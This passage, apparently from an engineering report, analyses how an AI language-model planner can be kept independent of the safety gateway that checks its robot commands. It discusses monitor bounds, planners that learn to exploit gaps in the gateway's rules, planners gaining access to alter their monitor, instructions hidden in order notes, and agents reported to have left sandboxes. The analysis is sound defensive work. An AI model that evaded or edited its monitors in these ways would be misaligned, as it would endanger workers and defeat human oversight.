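Annex F of Part 3 describes ways to keep software elements on one computer from interfering with each other. It is informative, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Independence in space means one element can't change data that another uses. Independence in time means one element can't make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or holding a shared resource too long.

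Memory protection in the processor can separate the planner and the gateway in space. The operating system can separate them in time by giving each a fixed slot, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10 for the gateway. Fixed slots may not be enough on a processor with several cores, because a program on one core can slow down another core by using their shared memory heavily.

In the earlier robot cell example, the arm and a person approached each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. If the planner delayed the gateway by 50 milliseconds, the gap would shrink by another 13 centimetres before the arm stopped.

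The 2025 draft of Part 3, on iTeh Standards, keeps this annex and has headings for the analysis of causes, for supporting software and for programming languages. Designers can easily overlook the evidence needed for supporting software. If an operating system keeps the planner out of the gateway's memory, the safety function relies on that operating system, which then needs evidence at the gateway's level. A separate safety controller, as in the robot cell, avoids this problem, but the two computers still share a network, a building and a group of engineers.

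### The beta factor

Engineers usually quantify shared hardware failures with the beta factor, *β*, which is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channel. Annex D of Part 6 gives a method for hardware-related common cause failures (IEC, 2010), and the first edition of that part already had tables for estimating *β* (IEC, 2000). Engineers score their answers to questions about matters such as separation, diversity, training and the environment, then convert the score into a value for *β*, typically between 0.5 and 10 per cent.

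Suppose the gateway has two channels, each of which develops undetected dangerous faults at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁶ an hour, and a technician tests both once a year. If the faults were independent, both channels would be out of action together at a rate of about

*λ*²*T* = (10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ an hour.

Shared causes add *βλ* to the failure rate. This is 2 × 10⁻⁸ an hour when *β* is 2 per cent, which is more than twice the independent part, and 10⁻⁷ an hour when *β* is 10 per cent. A third identical channel would hardly help, since many of the shared causes would affect it too.

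The beta factor suits two channels that do the same job and wear out in similar ways, so it doesn't suit the planner and the gateway. Because a language model's dangerous proposals don't come from worn hardware, the planner has no suitable failure rate *λ* to multiply by *β*. A designer who sets *β* = 2% for the planner and the gateway has assumed the degree of independence that the analysis was supposed to show.

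#### The common-cause score in ISO 13849

ISO 13849-1 uses a simpler test. Designers score a safety function's protection against common cause failures and need at least 65 points out of 100. The test applies to Categories 2, 3 and 4, and a passing score supports the assumption that *β* is no more than 2 per cent. In the 2015 edition, the points were:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Separation of the signal paths | 15 |
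| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and similar stresses | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of failure effects during design | 5 |
| Training of the designers | 5 |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Protection against heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

A gateway with two identical channels could score 80 points by meeting every criterion except the one for using different designs. It would pass even if both channels ran the same faulty program. This is acceptable because the score mainly addresses hardware, and other clauses deal with software faults.

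The score also covers only the channels within a safety function. The planner is not one of those channels, so a score of 80 points does not show whether the planner can disturb the gateway. Some of the scored measures still reduce that risk. For example, a gateway that withstands electromagnetic interference is less likely to fail when the planner's computer emits it.

### A dependent-failure analysis for the robot cell

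Process plants face the same problem with their control and protection systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes a range of designs. At one end, the two systems have separate networks, tools and computers, and often separate suppliers. In the next design, a simple data link connects them. In more integrated designs, they share a network, then an engineering workstation, and finally a computer. Separation is obvious in the first two designs, but the owner of an integrated system needs a checklist to show it.

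The planner in the robot cell needs a link to the gateway to send its commands, but the link can be simple. The table lists what the planner and gateway might still share.

| Shared item | How it could affect both | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | a voltage dip restarts the planner with old data and freezes the gateway | separate supply, and a monitor that cuts drive power if the voltage is wrong | fault injection with dips and surges |
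| Clock | a time server jumps back, and an old command looks new | the gateway times commands with its own clock | timing tests with a shifted server |
| Network | heavy traffic delays the planner's data and the scanner's readings | separate cable or a safety protocol | inspection, flooding tests |
| Sensors | a blind scanner hides a person from both | rated scanner with self-tests | fault injection with a blocked lens |
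| Maps | a moved fence leaves both with the wrong limits | the gateway compares the scanner's view with a stored outline | starting the cell with the fence moved |
| Libraries | the same routine gives both the wrong arm position | a different calculation in the gateway | component lists, measurements, proof |
| Engineering tools | one tool puts the same mistake into both | separate tools and access rights | tool assessment, comparison of the loaded program |
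| Staff | one engineer's misunderstanding affects both | separate teams | project records, independent assessment |
| Specification | both teams work from a list that omits a hazard | separate hazard study for the gateway | independent assessment, observation of the work |

#### Power, clock and network

The effect of a complete power cut is easy to predict, because the motors lose power and the brakes close. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, calls this principle "de-energize-to-trip". A partial loss is harder to predict. If a 24-volt supply drops to 17 volts for a fifth of a second, one circuit may keep working while another restarts. Engineers can inject voltage dips of different depths and lengths while the arm is moving, and check each time that the gateway either keeps working or cuts power to the drives.

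A shared clock is a less obvious dependence between the planner and the gateway. The gateway refuses old commands, and the simplest check compares a command's time stamp with the current time. If a command waits in a queue for ten seconds while a time server sets both computers' clocks back by ten seconds, the gateway will accept the command as new, although somebody may have moved a part in the meantime. A better gateway issues a fresh number every second, requires the planner to return it with the command, and measures how long that took with its own clock, so it doesn't need the planner's clock.

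The safest network design connects the scanner and drives to the gateway by their own cable, which an engineer can confirm by tracing it. If the scanner has to use the planner's network, its messages need their own protection. The assessors' guide from The 61508 Association lists errors to guard against, including lost, inserted, delayed, corrupted and reordered messages, and ordinary messages that the receiver mistakes for safety messages. Sequence numbers, sender identities, checksums and time limits let the gateway detect these errors and stop the arm. Engineers call this a black channel because they make no assumptions about the network between the two ends. A planner that floods the network can stop production, but it can't keep the arm moving by blocking the scanner's messages.

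Engineers should run the flooding test at the highest rate the link can carry and record the gateway's slowest reaction. If the gateway has 100 milliseconds to react and the slowest of a million reactions took 62, the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a slower one, so they also need to calculate the longest possible reaction time from the program and the processor.

#### Sensors, maps and libraries

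Engineers may want the planner to use the gateway's scanner, because it is accurate and already in place. Sending the planner a one-way copy of the readings prevents it from interfering with the gateway. But if the scanner misses somebody, the planner proposes full speed and the gateway permits it. On the view that the planner needs no safety rating, this is acceptable, since the gateway's rating already includes the scanner's failures. A designer who also wants safety credit for a planner that slows down near people can't claim it if the planner relies on the same scanner.

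The only map data the gateway needs are the positions of the fence and the fixed equipment. Many safety scanners can compare their measurements with a stored outline and switch off the machine if the two differ. An engineer can test this by moving the fence 10 centimetres and trying to start the cell.

Libraries are harder to separate because suppliers may not know what their products contain. Suppose the planner and the gateway use the same open-source routine to convert joint angles into positions, and the routine has a sign error that appears only when the arm is folded. Both wrongly calculate that the arm will pass half a metre from a person, and neither detects the error. Engineers can look for shared routines by comparing complete lists of the software in both components. They can also measure the arm's real position in a few hundred postures and compare it with the gateway's result,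 which would expose the error even if the lists were incomplete.

Buying the planner and gateway from different companies is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because two vendors can still use the same chip, operating system or library. The 61508 Association notes that control and protection systems with no link are likely to have different vendors and design teams, which gives some assurance that the design implicitly addresses common causes of failure. With an integrated product, the single vendor has to address these causes explicitly, and an outside certifier checks the result.

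#### Tools, staff and specification

AI adds a new way for the planner and gateway to share a mistake. If engineers use a language model to write the gateway's rules, and the planner is the same model or a closely related one, both may misunderstand a signal in the same way. In PLCWorld, this happened with one program and its formal check.

The draft scope of IEC 61508-3 on BSI's website includes software used to develop a safety-related system as safety-related software. The draft on iTeh Standards has a normative annex on confidence in development tools, which covers how to classify a tool by its use and plan its qualification. A language model that drafts the gateway's code would be difficult to qualify, so it is more practical to treat its code as untrusted and have somebody verify the finished code without the model's help.

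Components with no cable between them can still share a mistake if the same person works on both. For example, an engineer who believes that visitors enter only from the left may write this into both the planner's instructions and the gateway's rules. The 61508 Association prefers separate teams for the two systems, and recommends separate documents, test procedures and test methods. A small machine builder with only three engineers can still have one of them write the gateway's requirements before seeing the planner's, and pay someone outside the company to review them.

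IEC 61508 sets a minimum level of independence between the assessor and the developers. According to The 61508 Association, a SIL 2 assessment requires at least an independent person or department, and a SIL 4 assessment requires an independent organisation. Under Part 1, the stricter choice is more appropriate when the design or technology is new, so an independent department is easier to justify for the robot cell.

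A gap in the specification is the hardest shared cause of failure to find. If nobody realised that a technician can reach under the fence, neither the planner's instructions nor the gateway's rules will account for it, and every test against the specification will still pass. Watching people work in a similar cell for a few days is more likely to reveal the omission than running more of these tests.

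#### How strong the evidence is

The 61508 Association explains that Part 3 of IEC 61508 grades evidence by rigour, from R1 to R3. R1 has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with black-box tests that rely on the tester's judgement. R2 has objective criteria, such as measured test coverage of the program. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof or an architecture that guarantees the property. The standard's informal advice is R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 for SIL 3 where available, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

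The robot cell could therefore meet its target with R1 evidence throughout. For some items, though, R3 evidence takes almost no effort to obtain. For example, an inspector can confirm in ten minutes that no cable runs from the planner to the drives, which shows that the planner can't command them directly. For staff and the specification, careful judgement is the strongest evidence available on any budget. Designers should remove shared items where they can and save the assessor's time for the ones that remain.

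The third edition will probably make this kind of analysis more formal. The 2025 draft of Part 2, available on iTeh Standards, makes it a normative annex with headings for the architecture, how common cause failures spread, and the events that start them. The draft describes its list of these events as non-exhaustive, so designers can't rely on it alone.

### The CLEARSY Safety Platform

Some controllers have much of this protection built in. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes one from a French maker of railway safety systems. By then, certifiers had approved it three times for applications, and its design is suitable for functions up to SIL 4.

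The developer writes a specification and a program in the B language, a mathematical notation for software. A tool called Atelier B then helps prove that the program meets the specification. This proof replaces the usual unit and integration tests, but engineers still test the finished function.

Two separate tools turn the proven program into machine code. One is CLEARSY's own compiler, and the other translates the program into C, which the widely used compiler gcc then compiles. Each of the platform's two microcontrollers runs both versions in every cycle, and a safety library then performs a series of checks. If a check fails, for example because the results differ, the board switches off its outputs and does nothing more until someone resets it. A fault in one compiler therefore doesn't have to be found in advance, because the other compiler is unlikely to produce the same wrong result.

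The microcontrollers are ordinary commercial parts, and Lecomte and colleagues assume that each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour. The design stays below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ an hour only if no more than about one failure in 1,000 makes both microcontrollers produce the same wrong output. That is plausible for random faults, which rarely damage two chips in the same way in the same cycle.

A gateway on this platform would be well protected against faults in its own hardware and compilers. The application developer can't alter the built-in checks or switch them off to meet a deadline. But both versions of the machine code come from one B model. If the specification contains the wrong speed limit, the proof still succeeds and all the results agree. The microcontrollers are also the same type and read the same inputs.

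The version that Lecomte and colleagues describe has at most 28 digital inputs and outputs and no network messaging. It could serve as a simple gateway in which the planner chooses one of 32 approved movements by setting five wires on or off. This would remove most ways to interfere with the gateway, since five wires can't carry an oversized message, but it would also remove much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

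### Whether different designs fail independently

Running identical programs on two units offers no protection against a design fault in the program. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement. As Carrone recounts, the software in both failed when converting a number that was too large for the space available. The backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

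The natural way to make the planner and gateway more independent is to build them differently. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US research centre, divides such differences into three types: different technologies (such as analogue and digital), different approaches within one technology, and different architectures within one technology. A planner on a server and a gateway on a safety controller are both digital, so they don't count as different technologies. A motor that physically can't exceed a safe speed would count as a different technology, because no software fault can affect its limit.

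#### The experiment by Knight and Leveson

Using different designs reduces shared failures but doesn't make failures independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

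They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence.

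In the published counts, a single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the pair would have failed together only about 0.4 times in a million. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of more than 50, but a designer who multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 35.

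Some of the versions contained the same mistake. Others had different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, often because the geometry was unusual, such as when points lay almost on a straight line. Separate teams can avoid copying each other, but the same inputs may still be hard for all of them.

The experiment is limited as evidence about gateways because students wrote the versions, the program was short, and all the versions had the same task. A planner chooses a movement, while a gateway only checks distances and speeds, so their failures should have less in common than those of two radar programs. Nobody can tell from the experiment how much less.

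#### Hard situations

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended, explains such results. Let *θ*ₚ(*x*) be the probability that the planner makes a dangerous proposal in situation *x*, and *θ*ᵍ(*x*) the probability that the gateway would miss one there. Averaged over all situations, the probabilities are *p*ₚ and *p*ᵍ. If the two components fail independently within each situation, the probability that both fail is

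*p*ₚ × *p*ᵍ + Cov(*θ*ₚ, *θ*ᵍ).

The covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both the planner and the gateway. Suppose 1 per cent of situations in the robot cell are hard, perhaps because the arm is folded close to a wall. One in 10,000 of the planner's proposals is dangerous, and half of the dangerous proposals occur in these hard situations. The gateway misses 1 per cent of dangerous proposals in hard situations and none elsewhere, so it would miss one in 10,000 dangerous proposals if they were spread evenly across all situations.

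Multiplying the averages gives 10⁻⁸ per command, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 60 commands an hour, which is within PL d. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per command, because the planner makes a dangerous proposal in one of every 200 hard situations. That is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only within PL a.

The test set for the gateway needs dangerous proposals that the planner really made, in the situations where it made them. In operation, the gateway misses one dangerous proposal in 200, which is worse than the permitted one in 6,000. Engineers who test it in randomly chosen situations would not discover this, because there it appears to miss only one in 10,000.

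The covariance can also be negative, in which case the planner and gateway fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a planner that relies on cameras does worse in poor light, but a laser scanner still works in the dark. Designers can deliberately look for technologies with complementary weaknesses, which is a better reason to use different technologies than difference for its own sake.

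Language models appear to share many weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The questions were not about robots, but the result is a reason for caution about a gateway that uses one company's language model to check another's.

### When one channel may be perfect

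If the planner's and gateway's failure rates cannot safely be multiplied, engineers can instead estimate the probability that the gateway has any design faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, 2012) takes this approach. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so engineers estimate *p*_A, the probability that it fails on a random demand. Channel B is so simple that it may have no design faults, so they estimate *p*_B, the probability that it is imperfect.

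A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail on a random demand is therefore at most

*p*_A × *p*_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because they concern different kinds of event. Whether channel B has a fault was settled when its developers finished it. Once *p*_A is known, the presence of a fault in B doesn't change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The argument doesn't require the two channels to fail on different inputs, so Knight and Leveson's results don't undermine it.

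It does need several assumptions:

- Engineers know *p*_A for the kinds of demand that occur in operation.
- "Perfect" refers only to design faults, so the designer has to add random hardware failures separately.
- Channel B must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable.
- The two estimates must not depend on one shared doubt.

The last assumption is the most difficult. Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor who learns that A is worse than expected may also lose confidence in B, for instance because both depend on the same specification. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared error defeats both channels. The bound becomes

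*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B,

with the last two figures now estimated on the assumption that there is no such error. If *p*_A is 10⁻³ and *p*_B is 10⁻², their product is 10⁻⁵. A *C* of 10⁻³ raises the bound to about 10⁻³, a hundred times higher. The shared specification then matters far more than either component, which agrees with the item-by-item analysis of the robot cell.

#### Monitors

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a monitor, similar to a command gateway, that watches a complex system and intervenes when it breaks a safety rule. For continuous operation, the rate at which the complex system breaks the rule replaces *p*_A. If the planner makes 6 × 10⁻³ dangerous proposals an hour and the gateway has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, before adding hardware failures and shared errors. To reach 10⁻⁶ an hour with the same gateway, no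 more than one in 600,000 of the planner's proposals could be dangerous.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect gateway misses every dangerous proposal. It also expresses confidence in the gateway's design, not a steady accident rate. Out of 100 gateways developed to this standard, 99 might have no design fault that makes them miss a dangerous proposal, while one might miss up to 53 a year until someone corrects the fault.

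A better planner lowers the bound in proportion, which gives the graded view some mathematical support that IEC 61508 doesn't provide. On the unrated view, the designer assumes that all 60 commands an hour may be dangerous, so *p*_B would have to be below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. No inspection or proof could justify that much confidence in a program and its specification. Supporters of the unrated view don't attempt this calculation and rely instead on the rule in IEC 61508 that a function developed to all the standard's requirements may count as achieving its target.

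The argument requires a simple gateway. A developer can prove a few hundred lines of code that compare distances and speeds correct, perhaps with a method like CLEARSY's, and may reasonably claim a 99 per cent chance that they contain no fault. Nobody could make that claim when a language model writes the gateway's constraints, as in the first stage of RoboGuard. The gateway's *p*_B is then practically 1, so the bound is roughly the planner's own rate of dangerous proposals.

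Monitors can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat this risk separately because the monitored system can't protect against it. If a faulty gateway shuts off a reactor's cooling pump, it doesn't matter how good the planner was. For such plants, engineers have to estimate the probability that the gateway has a fault of this kind and multiply it by how often a gateway with that fault would intervene wrongly. In the robot cell, a false stop mostly just delays production.

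## Whether independence holds when the planner, its access or the gateway's rules change

Engineers usually demonstrate independence once, before the cell enters service. They inject voltage dips, flood the network with traffic, trace the cables and sign a report. Six months later, the supplier may have replaced the language model, a technician may have connected the planner to a new file server, and an engineer may have used an AI assistant to rewrite two of the gateway's rules. Part of the report would then no longer describe the cell, even though the safety controller's hardware is unchanged.

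### Planners trained with the gateway in place

A general language model has not normally encountered the gateway before installation. That changes if the owner retrains it on the cell's records or uses reinforcement learning with the gateway switched on. Owners have good reasons to do this. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers for a small simulated drone with a safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands much as a gateway does when it limits a speed. The drone broke a limit in about 0.2 per cent of training steps with the filter, compared with 82.8 per cent without it.

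The drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted space, so the task pushed it against the limits. Some controllers also lost points in training whenever the filter corrected them. The table gives their average scores out of 250 in the final tests.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
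| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Controllers trained with small penalties learned to rely on the filter and could hardly fly without it. Larger penalties removed that dependence, but every group still broke limits when the filter was off.

This is tolerable on the view that the planner needs no rating, because the gateway stays in place and its rating covers its failures. It undermines the graded view, under which the planner may receive credit for avoiding people by itself. That credit matters only when the gateway has failed, and a planner trained this way may behave worst then.

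Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues found the same problem less consistently in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 controllers on tasks such as docking a simulated spacecraft. In one two-dimensional set-up, controllers trained with a safety monitor docked successfully in 92 per cent of tests with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. In three dimensions, controllers that had lost points during training when the monitor intervened did equally well with or without it. Dependence on the monitor also varied with the random numbers used to start the training, so an engineer has to test each trained controller rather than the training method.

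The planner and gateway become even harder to separate if both learn. In *FAITH* (2026), the controller and its safety filter train in one loop, and the controller's reward contains no term for safety. If the training simulation leaves out a situation, neither component learns to handle it.

### Commands close to the gateway's limits

Training can also change how often the planner's commands make the gateway intervene. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) rewarded controllers for balancing a simulated machine with as few updates as possible, while a backup controller took over if the machine was about to tip too far. When the reward for waiting was high, controllers trained with one algorithm overshot the safe region and triggered the backup repeatedly. Versions saved earlier in the same training runs performed well, and a different algorithm produced controllers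 for the three main tasks that never needed the backup. A demand rate measured on one version may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both come from the same run.

Working near a limit is risky even when the gateway permits every command. Suppose that in one movement in 10 million, somebody approaches the arm while the scanner's error exceeds its allowance. The gateway then brakes slightly too late, which matters only if the arm was already close to the limit. If the arm makes 60 movements an hour and the old planner works that close in 1 per cent of them, there are 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous late stops an hour. If a new version works that close in 60 per cent of movements to save time, the rate rises to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is above the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶.

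Developers can also train a controller to need fewer and smaller corrections from its safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this by adding a training term that pulls the controller's commands towards the filter's corrected versions. This is usually an improvement, but the controller learns to avoid the commands that the filter corrects, which aren't always the dangerous ones. If the gateway misjudges distances when the arm is folded, training may teach the planner to favour folded movements because they are quick and never refused. If their share of all movements rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the dangerous commands that the gateway misses could rise twentyfold while the log shows fewer refusals.

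*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not limit the performance a controller can reach, which is the strongest result in favour of such training. The proof concerns productivity, not independence. It also assumes the same filter in training and operation, so a planner trained this way suits one particular gateway. When developers update the filter, the controller has to adapt again, as it did in the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

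Conversely, a planner that has never trained with a gateway can become unreliable when one corrects its commands. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A filter's corrections took the robot to positions that the models' training examples hardly covered, and the models' commands there became unreliable. Adding examples that reached the goal by different routes raised the share of tasks completed safely on a real arm from zero to as much as 90 per cent. Testing a planner on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it will propose after a gateway has limited its previous command.

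These experiments used small controllers or robot models, not language models that plan a day's work. A language model can also adapt without retraining, because its instructions may include a record of recent refusals.

### Which changes need a new impact analysis

Under IEC 61508, engineers must do an impact analysis before they modify a safety-related system. They identify which safety functions the change could affect and repeat the relevant development steps. An unrated planner isn't a safety-related system, so replacing its model doesn't automatically trigger this procedure. The designer has to specify in the safety case which changes trigger it.

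In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether the gateway (which they call a shield) is valid and whether the learned controller is acceptable. The gateway is valid only while its assumptions match the machine, and if they stop matching, engineers can recalculate the gateway's limits. The learned controller is acceptable only while it meets thresholds for its behaviour, such as how often it reaches its goal. If it falls short, developers have to retrain it and measure again.

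Their shield requires the distance to an obstacle to exceed the braking distance *mv*²/(2*F*), where *m* is the moving mass, *v* the speed and *F* the braking force. In the robot cell, an arm with a moving mass of 40 kilograms, a speed of 1 metre per second and a braking force of 100 newtons stops in 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres, as in the earlier calculation of the protective distance. If a technician fits a gripper 10 kilograms heavier, the arm needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres. The person also walks further in that time, so the required distance rises from 1.2 to about 1.4 metres. The gateway now brakes too late, although neither its program nor the planner has changed.

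In Stolz and colleagues' method, software automatically updates the shield when a model of the machine changes. For a gateway rated PL d, an automatic update would modify the safety function, so a person should verify the new limits before the arm moves.

| Change | What may stop being true | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | assumed demand rate, behaviour after a refusal | replay old inputs, recalculate the ratio of self-tests to demands |
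| Retraining with the gateway switched on | coverage measured with the old planner's proposals | new coverage tests, including proposals the gateway accepted |
| New gripper, load, brakes or layout | the gateway's stopping distances and map | recalculate and measure them |
| New limits in the gateway | the planner's performance under the old limits | test both together |
| New connection, account or shared service | non-interference | repeat the interference tests |

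How much work a new model requires depends on what the designer has claimed. If the safety case assumes that all 60 commands an hour may be dangerous, that assumption still holds, and only the coverage tests need attention. If it relies on failure-free hours, those hours must be counted again from zero.

Some changes arrive without notice, so the owner also needs an alarm based on how often the gateway refuses commands. Stolz and colleagues use this intervention rate as one measure of a controller's behaviour. The robot cell's gateway refuses about 14 commands a day. If refusals occurred independently, a day with more than 26 would happen by chance less than once a year, so 26 is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. Refusals from a language model come in clusters, so there will be some false alarms. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because the planner may have found a gap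 in the rules.

### Access to what the gateway depends on

A planner that can edit the gateway's limits, alter its sensor data or log in to its engineering laptop isn't independent of the gateway, even if tests at commissioning showed that it was. Planners usually get such access by accident, for example when someone gives the planner's account permission to read a shared folder and the same permission also allows writing.

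IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, includes a method for tracking these paths. Engineers divide the plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security requirements. Zones may communicate only through defined links called conduits. Safety-related equipment should have its own zone, and if engineers can't separate it from other equipment, they have to treat the whole zone as safety-related.

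For the robot cell, the planner's server is one zone, the gateway with its scanner and drives is another, and the engineering laptop is a third.

| Conduit | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|
| Planner to gateway | one command in a fixed format |
| Gateway to planner | state of the cell and reasons for refusals, one way |
| Laptop to gateway | new program or limits, only while an engineer turns a key |
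| Planner to laptop | none |

Each zone also receives a target security level, from SL 1 to SL 4, which describes the threat it must withstand, from accidental misuse to a well-funded specialist team. SL 2 is therefore unrelated to SIL 2. An AI planner is hard to place on this scale because it may have no hostile intent but still be able to write control code as well as a specialist. An attacker can also use that ability by hiding instructions in an order note, so choosing SL 1, the level for accidental misuse, would be unwise.

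A narrow command format makes the inward conduit much easier to test. If each message specifies one of 20 operations, one of 16 trays and one of 32 speeds, there are 10,240 possible commands. A test program that sends 100 a second can try them all on the gateway's message-reading software in under two minutes. No test could try every possible free-text message. Even with the narrow format, trying every message doesn't cover every state of the cell, so the coverage argument is still necessary.

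The safest choice for the outward conduit is hardware that can only transmit in one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. A read-only setting in software gives weaker protection because an administrator can change it by mistake. Neither option keeps the planner from learning the gateway's limits. Knowing them helps the planner avoid refusals, but could also help a manipulated planner look for gaps.

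The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance recommends that plants push data out to the AI without giving it persistent inbound access, and that data going on to business networks pass through one-way transfers with audited storage in between. It also recommends that owners log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control.

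This advice suits CISA's example of an AI that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. It is harder to apply to a planner, whose commands have to travel inwards. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Nobody reviews the robot cell's commands before the arm moves, and a gateway isn't the human oversight CISA means. The guidance also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants. Using a planner behind a fully independent gateway is consistent with that warning, but letting the planner change the gateway's settings is not. The guidance is voluntary and assigns no SIL or PL.

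In 2026, OpenAI reported more than once that its AI agents had left environments meant to isolate them. TR 5469 uses a sandbox as its example of the segregation needed for usage level D, so wherever they can, designers should support any claim of segregation by leaving out the cable connection or using a one-way link.

### Gateway rules written by AI

Planner and gateway can also become dependent through the person, or the model, that writes the rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, describe a system from April 2026 in which a language model turns written safety requirements into a formal condition. The prompt tells the model to act as a senior functional safety expert and gives it ISO 13849-1 and a description of the workplace. The model returns values for the maximum speed,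 the signal delay and the braking distance, and conventional steps combine them into the rule

*d* ≥ *v* × *T* + *d*₀.

Here *d* is the distance between person and robot, *v* is their maximum relative speed, and *T* is the delay from the camera to the safety decision. The offset *d*₀ allows for braking and could be, for example, 1.5 times the braking distance. The language model is used only at the design stage. In operation, a fixed program evaluates the rule on two identical computers, although a neural network still supplies the distance.

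In the earlier example, the rule gives too short a distance. The arm and the person approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the delay is 0.1 seconds, the braking distance is 0.2 metres and the offset is 0.1 metres, so the rule requires 0.26 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.56 metres. The protective separation distance was 1.2 metres. The missing 0.64 metres is the distance the person walks in the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to brake. A faster brake would reduce the error and a larger offset would hide it, but a second computer using the same rule would not detect it.

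The system includes a compliance check that stops the process if the fault-tolerance requirements appear inconsistent. However, it checks the language model's own output, so a misunderstanding can pass through both steps. ISO 13849-1 also doesn't give the braking distance of a particular robot. That figure has to come from the workplace description or the model's general knowledge, and an engineer needs to know which. Huang, Zhang and colleagues require engineering verification of the formal conditions.

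In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (October 2026), Kersting and Benndorf give the engineer a more explicit role. Their assistant writes programs for a programmable logic controller and has four levels of access: discussing the plant, writing code on request, having the code compiled when the engineer starts that step, and loading it into the controller once the engineer confirms. They demonstrated it on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant had lists of the plant's signals, labels and existing programs, but the engineers still had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

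The confirmation prevents a silent change to a running machine. It is not an independent review, because the person who confirms has been working with the assistant and may have accepted its description of the plant. In the published example, the engineer loads the program right after it compiles. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking functional correctness requires tests on real hardware or expert review, and they have not yet done a quantitative evaluation. This is a reasonable start for sorting discs, but a gateway needs more, because many programs in PLCWorld passed their check and then broke a safety rule in the simulated plant.

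To restore independence, somebody who has not seen the model's output should use a hazard study of the real cell to write down what the gateway must do, then calculate the expected answers for a few situations by hand. One such calculation would have exposed the missing 0.64 metres. Engineers then measure the arm's stopping distance with its heaviest load and compare it with the value in the rule. A second language model can also look for mistakes, but it cannot replace any of this review, because different models often make the same errors.

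The review is practical only if the rules are short. An engineer can check one formula with four quantities in a morning, but would probably skim 5,000 lines of generated code. The designer can therefore let AI draft rules if each is short enough for a person to rederive from the hazard.

### Change control as ordinary engineering

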